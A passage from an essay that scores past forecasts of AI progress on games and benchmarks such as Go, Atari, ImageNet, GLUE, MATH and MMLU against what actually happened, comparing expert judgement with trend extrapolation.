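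Guesses made without a curve ranged widely. A 1997 *New York Times* article, which Wei quotes, suggested that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go. That same year John Tromp, a researcher and strong amateur player, bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He won four games to none in 2010, then lost three to one to Zen19 in January 2012, about a year after the bet's deadline. Shortly before AlphaGo, Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, thought a program that could beat the best humans was about a decade away. Michael Bowling, who had led work that essentially solved a form of poker, thought it would take five years at most. Whether AlphaGo seems to have shocked the experts therefore depends on which of these two forecasts is quoted.

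### Whether AlphaGo was ahead of the trend

In early 2016, before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that people were comparing Go programs built under very different conditions. One or two people had written Facebook's program. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20, and its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, more than any earlier Go program on record. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo's rating was about 2200 on the smallest hardware and well over 3000 on the largest. More hardware alone thus took AlphaGo from amateur to professional level. By contrast, programs took more than thirty years to go from human beginner to superhuman level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

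Brundage also pointed out that DeepMind's chart of rival programs omitted the newest ones. Facebook's program had gained two or three ranks within months by using neural networks, and Zen's experimental version had reportedly improved in the same way. He concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend in reported strength. He left open whether it was ahead of a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort, since hardly anyone was modelling such trends.

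One objection is that Brundage made his adjustments after the result. A blog post indexed in Scene Wiki's *AlphaGo* makes the point sarcastically, describing a person who dismisses AlphaGo as continuing an Elo trend line that the same person has only just drawn. Brundage had said publicly before the result that Coulom was too pessimistic, but he had published no adjusted curve with a date on it, so there is nothing to score. Each of his adjustments also made AlphaGo look less surprising.

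The hardware explanation also seems incomplete. AlphaGo's neural networks, choosing moves without looking ahead, played about as well as the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of games to choose a move. That gain came from the method and the computing power DeepMind had used for training, so more chips during a match can't account for it. Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster of comparable size, which would have helped to show how much of AlphaGo's advantage came from its match hardware.

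A third difficulty would remain even if Brundage were right about the hardware. His adjustment explains the jump, but to use the adjusted trend in 2014, a forecaster would have had to predict that a company would assign a large team and hundreds of chips to a board game, which they could not have inferred from Go ratings.

### Atari

The Atari benchmark tests whether a single learning method can master about fifty old video games, training on each one separately. Researchers scale each game's score so that random play is 0% and a professional game tester's result is 100%. They usually report the median across games, because one enormous score can distort the mean. Scores can go far above 100%, though Brundage noted that there must be some upper limit because playing time is fixed for each game.

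In April 2016 Brundage extended the best median Atari scores with both a straight line and an exponential curve. In May he forecast a median of 190–250% by the end of the year, roughly the range between the two extrapolations. In January 2017 he judged this about right, since two new DeepMind results fell near the bottom and top of the range. A year later, Brundage's *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) put the 2016 record at about 150%, or about 250% for a system that researchers had tuned separately for each game. By then he had made explicit that only systems using the same settings for all games should count. By that rule, the 2016 forecast was at least 40 percentage points too high.

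For the end of 2017, he gave an 80% chance that the best median would be between 300% and 500%, a 60% chance that it would be between 400% and 500%, and a 60% chance that the best mean would rise from 877% to between 1,500% and 4,000%. All three forecasts came true. A system called Ape-X reached a median of 434%, and at least one paper reported means above 1,500%. If 400%, the middle of his wider median range, is treated as a single-number forecast, it missed by 34 points, compared with 284 for a baseline that assumed the median would stay at 150%.

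Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher whom Brundage asked to check the grading, pointed out that Ape-X used far more computation than earlier systems. He thought that none of the three forecasts had come true if computing power was held constant. The best median Brundage could find with resources similar to those of 2016 was 223%, from the Rainbow system. Compared with that, the middle of his range was 177 points too high, while the no-change baseline was only 73 points too low. Brundage had not specified computing power in his forecasts, so he was entitled to count them as correct, and he published the caveat alongside the grades.

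He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster states and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. His twelve forecasts for 2017, on many AI topics, scored 0.22. The three Atari forecasts above average 0.12 and the other nine average 0.26, so his whole advantage over chance comes from the extrapolated curves. Bellemare's stricter reading implies that all three failed, which would raise their average to 0.45 and the overall score to 0.31. Three forecasts about one benchmark are little evidence either way, especially since one forecast's range lies inside another's.

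Brundage's forecast for a single game, Montezuma's Revenge, went worse. Players of the game must explore for a long time before they earn any points. He gave a 70% chance that some system would score above 120% on it, but none did so reliably in 2017, and he blamed his reliance on a few optimistic experts. Experts could also be too pessimistic about the hard games. According to AI Impacts' *Atari early*, the median respondent to a 2016 survey gave AI a 10% chance of mastering all Atari games by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard set in 2020, and AI Impacts judged it more likely than not that the task in the survey had become feasible.

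### What the rising curves depended on

The table sets out the game forecasts that gave a date and rested on a trend.

| Who and when | Data and method | Value forecast | Outcome | Level error | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig, 1995 | Ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, mechanical extrapolation | Machine passes the best human in 1997 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov, May 1997 | No rating forecast | None, to the nearest year |
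| Hearn, 2008 | MoGo's gain per doubling of computation, mechanical extrapolation | Go program equals an 8-dan professional in about 2040 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | No rating forecast | 24 years too late |
| Yamashita, 2011 | Strength of Go programs to 2011, extrapolation | Superhuman Go in 2015 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | No rating forecast | One year too early |
| Brundage, May 2016 | Best median Atari scores, range judged by eye from two fitted curves | 190–250% at end of 2016 | About 150%, or 250% with tuning for each game | At least 40 points too high, or none | Too early, or none |
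| Brundage, January 2017 | The same, with newer scores | 300–500% at end of 2017 | 434%, or 223% with similar computing power | None, or at least 77 points too high | None, or too early |

The long improvement in computer chess took a great deal of computing power. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), a study of five fields including chess and Go, attributes 49% to 94% of the improvement in those fields to computing power, and finds that steady gains in performance needed exponential growth in computation. In *performance trends in ai*, srconstantin (2017) points out that DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on different hardware showed the same pattern. Extrapolating chess ratings by date was reliable for decades because chips improved steadily regardless of interest in chess, and programmers kept refining the same basic method of searching ahead.

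In the 2010s AI developers increased their computing power mainly by buying more chips rather than waiting for faster ones. The computation used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* puts the growth at about tenfold a year and attributes it mainly to researchers buying more chips and running them in parallel. Hearn's eight stones required 16 doublings of computing power, a 65,000-fold increase. That takes 32 years at one doubling every two years, but less than five at tenfold a year. The comparison is rough, since Hearn was counting computation during a game and OpenAI was counting computation during training, but it suggests that his assumption about the growth of computing power contributed more to the error in his forecast than his estimate of how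 much each doubling would improve play.

DeepMind changed the method, the hardware and the spending on Go at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much each contributed. In Atari, the median score stayed on its exponential path partly because researchers used much more computation. A forecaster who had known in January 2017 that the amount of computation would stay flat should have forecast a much lower score.

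## Image recognition and language understanding

Unlike the Elo ratings used for games, most tests of image recognition and language understanding give a percentage, so a forecaster has to judge how close to 100% a system can get. In the 2010s researchers often used human accuracy as the reference point. Several expected machines to reach it later than they did.

### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels and showing one of ten kinds of animal or vehicle. A system learns from 50,000 of them and then has to label the other 10,000.

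In April 2011 the computer-vision researcher Andrej Karpathy labelled 400 CIFAR-10 images by hand and got 94% right. The best program at the time scored about 80%. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), he guessed that it would be hard to go above 80% but that improvements might reach 85–90%. He thought there were too few training images to cover all the breeds, poses and angles in the test, and said his forecast depended on that assumption.

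*Measuring the Progress of AI Research* lists dated scores for CIFAR-10. A deep neural network reached 88.8% in June 2012, and another system reached 90.5% that December, 20 months after the forecast. In February 2015 a system passed Karpathy's own score of 94%, and he added a note to the post calling the prediction "way off". HyperAI's *Image Classification On Cifar 10* now shows top scores of 99.5%, and Codesota's *CIFAR-10* marks the test as saturated, with no meaningful change in scores for at least two years.

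Karpathy's forecast named a ceiling and no date. As a ceiling, even the top of his range was at least 9.5 points too low.

### ImageNet and the human error rate

ImageNet is a much harder test. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that ran on it from 2010. Systems had to identify which of 1,000 kinds of object a photograph showed, after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Each system could make five guesses per image, and the "top-5 error" is the share of images for which all five were wrong. The winning system's top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014.

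The usually quoted human error rate on ImageNet, 5.1%, is that of one person, Karpathy. In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014), he describes building a screen that showed the test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. Colleagues who tried it had error rates of 13–15%. Karpathy practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, at about one a minute. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same images. More than a third of Karpathy's mistakes came from confusing similar things such as dog breeds, and about a quarter came from not realising that the right category was on the list.

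Karpathy's 5.1% error rate came from 1,500 images, so chance alone could move it by about a point either way. The error rate also depends on who does the labelling. A second trained annotator, who labelled fewer images, had an error rate of 12%. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task with little preparation, and their median error rate was 19%. Karpathy later estimated that a team of very dedicated experts might get down to 3%, with about 2% as an optimistic limit. Machines therefore reached "human level" in 2012, 2015 or 2016, depending on whether they are compared with the untrained volunteers, Karpathy or the hypothetical expert team.

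In September 2014 Karpathy wrote that people would "soon" need significant effort, expertise and time to beat the best systems. He gave no date, so the forecast can't be scored exactly, but it came true within months. In February 2015 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94%, but cautioned that this did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general. Karpathy said he was astonished by the speed.

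The organisers retired the ImageNet classification contest after 2017, when the winning entry had an error rate of 2.25%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). AI Index (2021) reported that scores on some of the largest image tests had begun to flatten. Researchers still use ImageNet, usually with the stricter "top-1" score, which allows one guess. Harder tests have followed, but *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in one of them, ImageNet-Hard, have wrong labels.

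### GLUE, SuperGLUE and the Winograd challenge

The GLUE benchmark averages scores on nine language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or whether two questions mean the same thing. Wang, Singh and colleagues introduced it in *GLUE* in April 2018. They described their own best system's score as fairly low and wanted the test to encourage better general methods, but they did not forecast how long that would take.

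A year later, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance on GLUE in *Human vs. Muppet*. They paid crowdworkers to study short instructions and 20 examples for each task, then took the majority answer of five workers on up to 500 test questions. The workers averaged 87.1. Nangia and Bowman called this estimate conservative because the workers had far less practice than the systems, some of which had trained on hundreds of thousands of examples. The best system's score had risen from 70.0 at GLUE's launch to 83.9 by 24 May 2019, and Nangia and Bowman warned that little room for improvement remained. By early July, less than 15 months after the launch, a system had passed the human estimate with a score of 88.4.

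GLUE's makers replaced it with SuperGLUE, a set of eight tasks that includes the two hardest from GLUE. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) reported a score of 71.5 for their best system and 89.8 for people. They wrote, "We believe these gaps will be challenging to close," and expected significant progress to require substantive innovations in machine learning. Google's T5 model scored 88.9 in October 2019, about five months after the test appeared. Systems from Google and Microsoft passed the human score in January 2021.

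The date of that last step means little, because the model and human scores were within a point of each other and the human score is uncertain. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) points out that different teams had measured human performance on different SuperGLUE tasks, and that some estimates used only 100 questions. It also describes many other language tests as saturated.

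The Winograd Schema Challenge lasted longer. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Each question contains an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Guessing scores 50%, and people score around 95%. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recall in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that the reasoning it required seemed far beyond the technology of the time. At the only official contest, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on 60 similar pronoun problems.

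The first system to do better than chance on the original questions of the Winograd Schema Challenge scored 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). On the standard set of questions, one system scored 72.5% in May 2019 and another scored 90.1% that November. Kocijan and colleagues now regard the challenge as largely overcome, but they do not think that solving it demonstrates common sense.

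Some researchers had predicted this at the start. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, wrote to one of the creators of the Winograd Schema Challenge that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow problem without solving language understanding. Two months later Ed Hovy, a language researcher, said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably crack it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when his system scored 72.5%.

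These statements about GLUE, SuperGLUE and the Winograd challenge described how hard the tasks looked and were not extrapolations. The benchmarks' designers also had a reason to choose tasks that looked hard. SuperGLUE selected its tasks partly because existing methods did badly on them. Forecasters can learn from such results how far current systems have to go, but very little about how fast the next ones will improve.

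### The Metaculus tournament

Many precise questions with dates make a better test of human forecasters. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a set from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The AI Progress Tournament had 111 questions about dates between six months and more than six years away. They covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, the number of research papers in various fields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. The tournament was separate from a 2021 contest on four benchmarks, two of them visual.

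By June 2023, 69 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed them using the log score. This score divides the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome by the probability that an even spread over the whole range would have given it, then takes the base-2 logarithm. A forecast no better than the even spread scores zero, and each extra point means twice as much probability on the outcome. The tournament's average was 0.70, or about 1.6 times the even spread, compared with 2.17, or about 4.5 times, for all such questions on Metaculus. Forecasts with longer horizons did not score noticeably worse.

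Prieto then checked for bias by measuring how much of the forecasters' probability lay below the true value on each question. This should average about half if forecasters are unbiased, and it did across all the questions. But forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of papers. They had also overestimated the economic indicators, but so slightly that it could be due to chance.

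It is tempting to conclude that AI advances quickly on tests while its effect on the world lags behind. Prieto saw several problems with this reading:

- Some of the other measures have little to do with AI. One used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.
- The number of new papers over a few months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth.
- The largest misses on computing hardware came from spikes in the price of graphics chips, which pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners probably caused.
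- Most of the questions closed out before ChatGPT or soon after it, so the pattern might not last.

He was about 80% confident that the forecasters really had underestimated benchmark progress, but he expected them to learn from it.

Peter Mühlbacher, who works for Metaculus, objected to the comparison of log scores. Many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their answers were known, which is unusual on the site, and earlier forecasts should be expected to score lower. This seems a good reason not to conclude that the forecasters were unusually bad at AI.

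Forecasters erred in both directions on the individual image questions. In Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be* (2020), 74 people forecast a top-1 score of 86.6% for June 2021, and the result was 86.78%. On a similar question for the following January, the forecast was too low by a larger margin. The forecasters also underestimated an image-classification index defined by the organisers, then overestimated it seven months later. Their longest-range image forecast was for miniImageNet, a test in which a system sees a single example of each category. It came due in December 2024, too late for Prieto's analysis, and was too high.

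| Who and when | Data and method | Value forecast | Outcome | Level error | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, April 2011 | Best CIFAR-10 score (80%) and 400 images labelled by hand, judgement | Ceiling of 85–90% | 90.5% by December 2012, 99.5% since | At least 9.5 points too low | No date forecast |
| Metaculus, winter 2020–21 | Users' combined judgement | ImageNet top-1, 86.6% in June 2021 | 86.78% | 0.2 points too low | Too late |
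| Metaculus, early 2021 | The same | ImageNet top-1, 87% in January 2022 | 88.3% | 1.3 points too low | Too late |
| Metaculus, winter 2020–21 | The same | Image index, 116 in June 2021 | 118.29 | 2.3 too low | Too late |
| Metaculus, early 2021 | The same | Image index, 124 in January 2022 | 121.13 | 2.9 too high | Too early |
| Metaculus, early 2021 | The same | miniImageNet, 88.1% in December 2024 | 86.11% | 2.0 points too high | Too early |

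Metaculus plans to settle a long-range forecast on 13 December 2026. The median prediction for the best top-1 score on ImageNet at that time is 93.7%.

### Whether a curve would have done better

Prieto compared the tournament forecasts with an even spread, a much weaker baseline than a trend line or a forecast of no change, so the results don't show whether people forecast more accurately than a trend line would have. Forecasters may have stayed too close to the current record. If so, a trend line would have helped, but it could also have worsened the forecasts that were too high.

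ImageNet allows a fairer check because the contest produced one winning score a year, but the choice of scale matters a great deal. srconstantin (2017), in *more on progress in image recognition*, withdrew an earlier claim that progress was slowing. Accuracy has to flatten as it approaches 100%, but the logarithm of the error rate can keep falling steadily, as it had on most of the image tests srconstantin plotted.

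A forecaster in September 2014 could have fitted a line to the logarithms of the five winning errors up to then and extended it to the next three contests. This line implies that the error falls by about 30% a year. The forecaster could also have extended a straight line through the errors themselves, or assumed no change.

| Contest | Line through log errors | Straight line | No change | Winning error |
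|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 5.0% | Below zero | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| September 2016 | 3.7% | Below zero | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| July 2017 | 2.8% | Below zero | 6.7% | 2.3% |

The log line beats the no-change baseline every year, while the straight line is useless within 16 months. The log line reaches Karpathy's 5.1% in November 2015, nine months after a system did. Starting from the 2014 score and applying the same yearly fall would have moved the date to May 2015. Either forecast would have made the February 2015 result less astonishing. However, this is a backtest, and the choice of a log scale is partly due to hindsight. A logistic curve, which a forecaster might well have chosen in 2014, gives 4.6% for December 2015.

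On CIFAR-10 the same method does well at first but later overshoots. Extrapolating the record scores from July 2011 to December 2012 gives 97.2% for the end of February 2015, when the best score was 96.5%. For April 2017 it gives 99.1%, but the best score on Eckersley and Nasser's list was still 96.5%. Nobody could have used this trend to correct Karpathy's forecast of April 2011, because the gains that define the trend came later.

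A straight line through GLUE's scores, from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019, reaches the human score in late August, about seven weeks after a system passed it. SuperGLUE was new and had no curve to extrapolate, but a forecaster could have assumed GLUE's pace of about one point a month. That puts human level in October 2020, three months too early. The same calculation gives about 77 for October 2019, when T5 scored 88.9. The forecast missed both this jump and the near halt in progress that followed just below the human score, and its date was nearly right only because the two errors offset each other.

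Extending the curve would have failed on the Winograd questions. GLUE included a version of them, and in May 2019 Nangia and Bowman found that no system had beaten the 65.1% scored by always giving the most common answer. Some researchers suspected that the task was broken. Extrapolating the flat line would have predicted 65.1%, but by early July a system had scored 90.4%. Hovy's remark about a graduate student was a better guide than the scores, although he gave no date either.

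## Examinations in mathematics and general knowledge

Language systems matched human scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE within two years of each test's launch, so researchers turned to exams that most people would fail. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict scores on two such exams, MMLU and MATH. The MATH forecasts are the contest's best-known error. Other forecasts from the contest came close, and one was too high.

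### What the examinations ask

MMLU is a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, ranging from high-school to professional level. When the test came out in September 2020, most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 scored 44%, according to Planned Obsolescence. Experts score about 90% in their own subjects.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from competitions for high-school students, each with a worked solution. Systems must produce their own answers instead of choosing from options. A problem in the style of MATH would ask how many divisors of 360 are multiples of 6 (the answer is 12). The computer science students who tried the test scored between 40% and 90%, while the best AI system scored 6.9%.

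Hendrycks and colleagues also found that accuracy on MATH rose very slowly as models got larger. They wrote that if this continued, substantial progress would need better methods and not just scale. In *Import AI 240*, Clark (2021) described MATH as "unbeatable" and said that making models bigger did not help. At least one person told Steinhardt's group, which had helped to build the test, that it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

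### The 2021 contest

Steinhardt ran the contest from August to the end of September 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) puts the number of participants at 60 to 70. They forecast the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, Something Something v2 (which tests recognition of what happens in short videos) and a version of CIFAR-10 whose photographs have been deliberately altered to mislead the system.

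Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool spread over the four years, with larger payouts for longer horizons. That averaged about $80 per person per benchmark. Forecasters gave a full probability distribution for each date. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, under which people earn most on average by stating the probabilities they believe.

The table gives the group's median forecasts. The 2023 outcomes come from *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The last MATH outcome is based on a separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), which closed at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. A record can't fall, so the best score six months later was at least that high.

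| Who and when | Data and method | Value forecast | Outcome | Level error | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, August–September 2021 | Best MATH score (6.9%), combined judgement | MATH, 12.7% in June 2022 | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low | None |
| The same | The same | MATH, 21% in June 2023 | 69.6% | 48.6 points too low | One year too late |
| The same | The same | MATH, 52% in June 2025 | At least 94.8% | At least 42.8 points too low | Two to three years too late |
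| The same | MMLU scores (44% for GPT-3), combined judgement | MMLU, 57.1% in June 2022 | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low | About seven months too late |
| The same | Video scores, combined judgement | Something Something v2, 73.0% in June 2022 | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low | Too late |
| The same | Scores on altered images, combined judgement | CIFAR-10 with altered images, 70.4% in June 2022 | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high | Too early |

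The forecasters also gave ranges. For MATH, they thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely in June 2022 and gave a range of roughly 40% to 60% for June 2025. The 2022 results on MATH and MMLU fell outside their 90% ranges, and those on the other two benchmarks fell inside but towards the edges.

The timing error in the first row is real. Google's Minerva, which scored 50.3%, came out on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. Until then the record had been about 7%. If the forecasts had been scored a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost 6 points too high, and the no-change baseline would have been nearly perfect. On the due date, the baseline missed by 43 points and the forecasters by 38, so the forecasters' error was only about an eighth smaller. On MMLU their error was less than half the baseline's, if GPT-3's 44% counts as the latest score. Steinhardt's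 later list of MMLU results also includes a specially trained GPT-3 at 53.9%, and with that as the baseline, their error was only about a quarter smaller.

The forecasters may have done badly because the pay was low or because Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the limit might have mattered for MMLU but did not think it explained MATH. He had not used the full width allowed on MATH, and the actual score of 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score with no limit on the distribution. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

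Steinhardt had expected less than any of them. He wrote that the forecast of 52% by 2025 had changed his expectations considerably and that he was curious how the forecasters were reasoning. He suspects that most machine-learning researchers would have guessed even lower, but none had recorded a forecast.

### What a curve could have shown in 2021

In August 2021, the only record for extrapolating MATH scores by date was 6.9%, set in March, and one score is not enough to fit a trend. Scores could also be plotted against model size, but that line was nearly flat. Either way, the forecast was about 7%, which was accurate until 29 June 2022. The next day, the best score rose to about 50%, 43 points above the forecast.

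The Hypermind medians look like a fitted curve. The odds of a correct answer start at 0.07 and rise to about 0.15 in 2022, 0.27 in 2023, 0.45 in 2024 and 1.08 in 2025. They roughly double every year, which is close to a straight line on the logit scale. Nothing in MATH's own scores supported that pace, so the forecasters presumably carried it over from other tests or simply thought it reasonable. Minerva raised the odds by a factor of almost 14 in one step, which would have taken nearly four years at the forecast rate.

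Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, went through the reasons for Minerva's success:

- It wrote out its reasoning before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.
- Google had trained it further on technical papers and web pages, and took care to keep the formulas that earlier data collection had often thrown away.
- It produced many solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer, which alone added almost 17 points.
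- It was very large, with 540 billion parameters, but the version with 62 billion scored only 7 points less.

The last figure suggests that size alone would have achieved little. Making the model 8.7 times larger is about three doublings, so each doubling added a little over 2 points. At that rate, closing the 43-point gap between the old record and Minerva would have taken about 19 doublings, or a model more than 500,000 times larger. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that scale would not be enough. They gave no date, though, and readers who took them to mean that progress would be slow were adding their own assumption about how soon somebody would find better methods, which Google had within 16 months.

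The scores available in 2021 came from models that didn't write out their reasoning or vote among several answers. A reader commenting on Steinhardt's post recalled that the only results then were for GPT-2 with extra training and GPT-3 prompted with a few examples. Even a curve fitted carefully to those scores would have described how models performed without these techniques.

Other benchmarks would have been a better guide. The same reader mentioned LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year, almost exactly the jump on MATH. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland (2022) says he mistakenly neglected such cases and underestimated how many easy improvements people would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models. But the reader picked LAMBADA knowing how MATH had turned out, and Lifland says he hadn't seen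 a thorough analysis of how fast scores on new tests usually rise. In 2021, such cases would have justified a much wider range, perhaps with some probability on a score above 50%, but not a forecast of 50%.

### The forecasts for 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, which he and his research group had worked out in about an hour. For MATH he first extended past progress in a straight line at 2.9 points a month, which gave 85.1%. (The two scores imply about 2.7 points a month and a forecast of 83%.) On other datasets, a large early gain was usually followed by slower ones, so he guessed that MATH scores would rise at 60% of their earlier pace, which gave 71%. He also got 71% by listing the improvements that researchers could still make to Minerva. He raised his median to 73% because the Metaculus crowd was at 74%.

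| Who and when | Data and method | Value forecast for June 2023 | Outcome | Level error | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | Two MATH scores, mechanical extrapolation | MATH, 85.1% | 69.6% | 15.5 points too high | Too early |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | The same scores and a list of likely improvements, trend-informed judgement | MATH, 73% | 69.6% | 3.4 points too high | Too early |
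| Metaculus, July 2022 | Users' combined judgement | MATH, 74% | 69.6% | 4.4 points too high | Too early |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | Users' combined judgement | MATH, 64.1% | 69.6% | 5.5 points too low | Too late |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | MMLU scores since 2020 and likely improvements, trend-informed judgement | MMLU, 82% | 86.4% | 4.4 points too low | Too late |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | Users' combined judgement | MMLU, 72.5% | 86.4% | 13.9 points too low | At least eight months too late |

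Judgement clearly improved on linear extrapolation for MATH, where the line ran through two scores with a sudden jump between them. It added nothing on MMLU, which had a longer series of scores. Steinhardt estimated that MMLU scores had been rising by 1.2 points a month. Extending that rate from the record of 67.5% gives 82%, the same as his median forecast after an hour's discussion. The no-change baseline missed by 19 points on both tests, slightly worse than the crude line did on MATH.

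The new MATH record came from OpenAI researchers who had trained GPT-4 further on mathematics. Steinhardt checked whether his forecast had been right for the reasons he gave. Of the 18-point gain he counted, he attributed about 8 points to training the model on step-by-step solutions and most of the rest to GPT-4 being larger and better trained. He had listed most of these sources in advance, but had forgotten that a larger model would also learn from more text. The split is his guess, since OpenAI published few details about GPT-4.

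The size of his error also depended on the contest rules. The same OpenAI paper had a method for choosing among many answers that scored about 10 points higher than voting, but Steinhardt excluded it because the researchers had trained it on data that the rules did not allow. Had he counted it, the record would have been about 80% and his forecast about 7 points too low. By August another group had reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with the ability to run code. Commenters on Steinhardt's post then argued over whether that result should count, since students may not use calculators in the competitions the problems come from.

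Steinhardt ranked himself and Metaculus first and Hypermind last, but acknowledged that two questions are a small basis for a ranking. He had helped write both tests, and on MATH he made forecasts and also settled any doubt about the outcome, which he called "a bit sketchy". He ranked Hypermind last entirely because of MMLU. He thought it had done better than he had on MATH, because its range was narrower and still contained the result.

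### Superforecasters and domain experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record on forecasting questions of all kinds. Participants made forecasts and then tried to persuade those who disagreed. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to four outcomes in AI, one of which involved QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension.

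| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave two to four times as much probability to the actual outcomes as the superforecasters did, but the four results are not independent. The same few language models drove all of them, so anyone who expected strong language models would have done well on every row. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better partly because they knew of Minerva in time. In the first stage of the tournament, in about July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. By the final stage, at least one participant was citing Steinhardt's contest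 as a warning not to underestimate progress.

Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The forecasters were not cautious about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

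Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped, but even the median showed no advantage over extending the trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. MATH scores rose quickly between 2021 and 2022, so this result is weaker support for extrapolating benchmark curves than it seems.

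### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six hard problems over two days. In November 2021 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, looked for a question on which their predictions differed and chose whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025. Christiano (2022) reports in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano put the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem of any one year at only 4%. He thought gold was more likely because solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough to win it, and because one year's problems might happen to suit an AI.

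Neither forecaster extrapolated a curve. Christiano wrote that "we have ~no trend to extrapolate". Systems had only begun to solve problems of this type, and few people had worked on the task.

AI systems reached the silver standard in July 2024 and gold in July 2025. Christiano confirmed that the question had resolved in Yudkowsky's favour. Under their agreed rule, Yudkowsky earned one "bit" of credit, meaning that someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have gained only an eighth of a bit, because both had expected that outcome. Christiano added that neither had thought about the question very carefully and that it would be reasonable not to update much.

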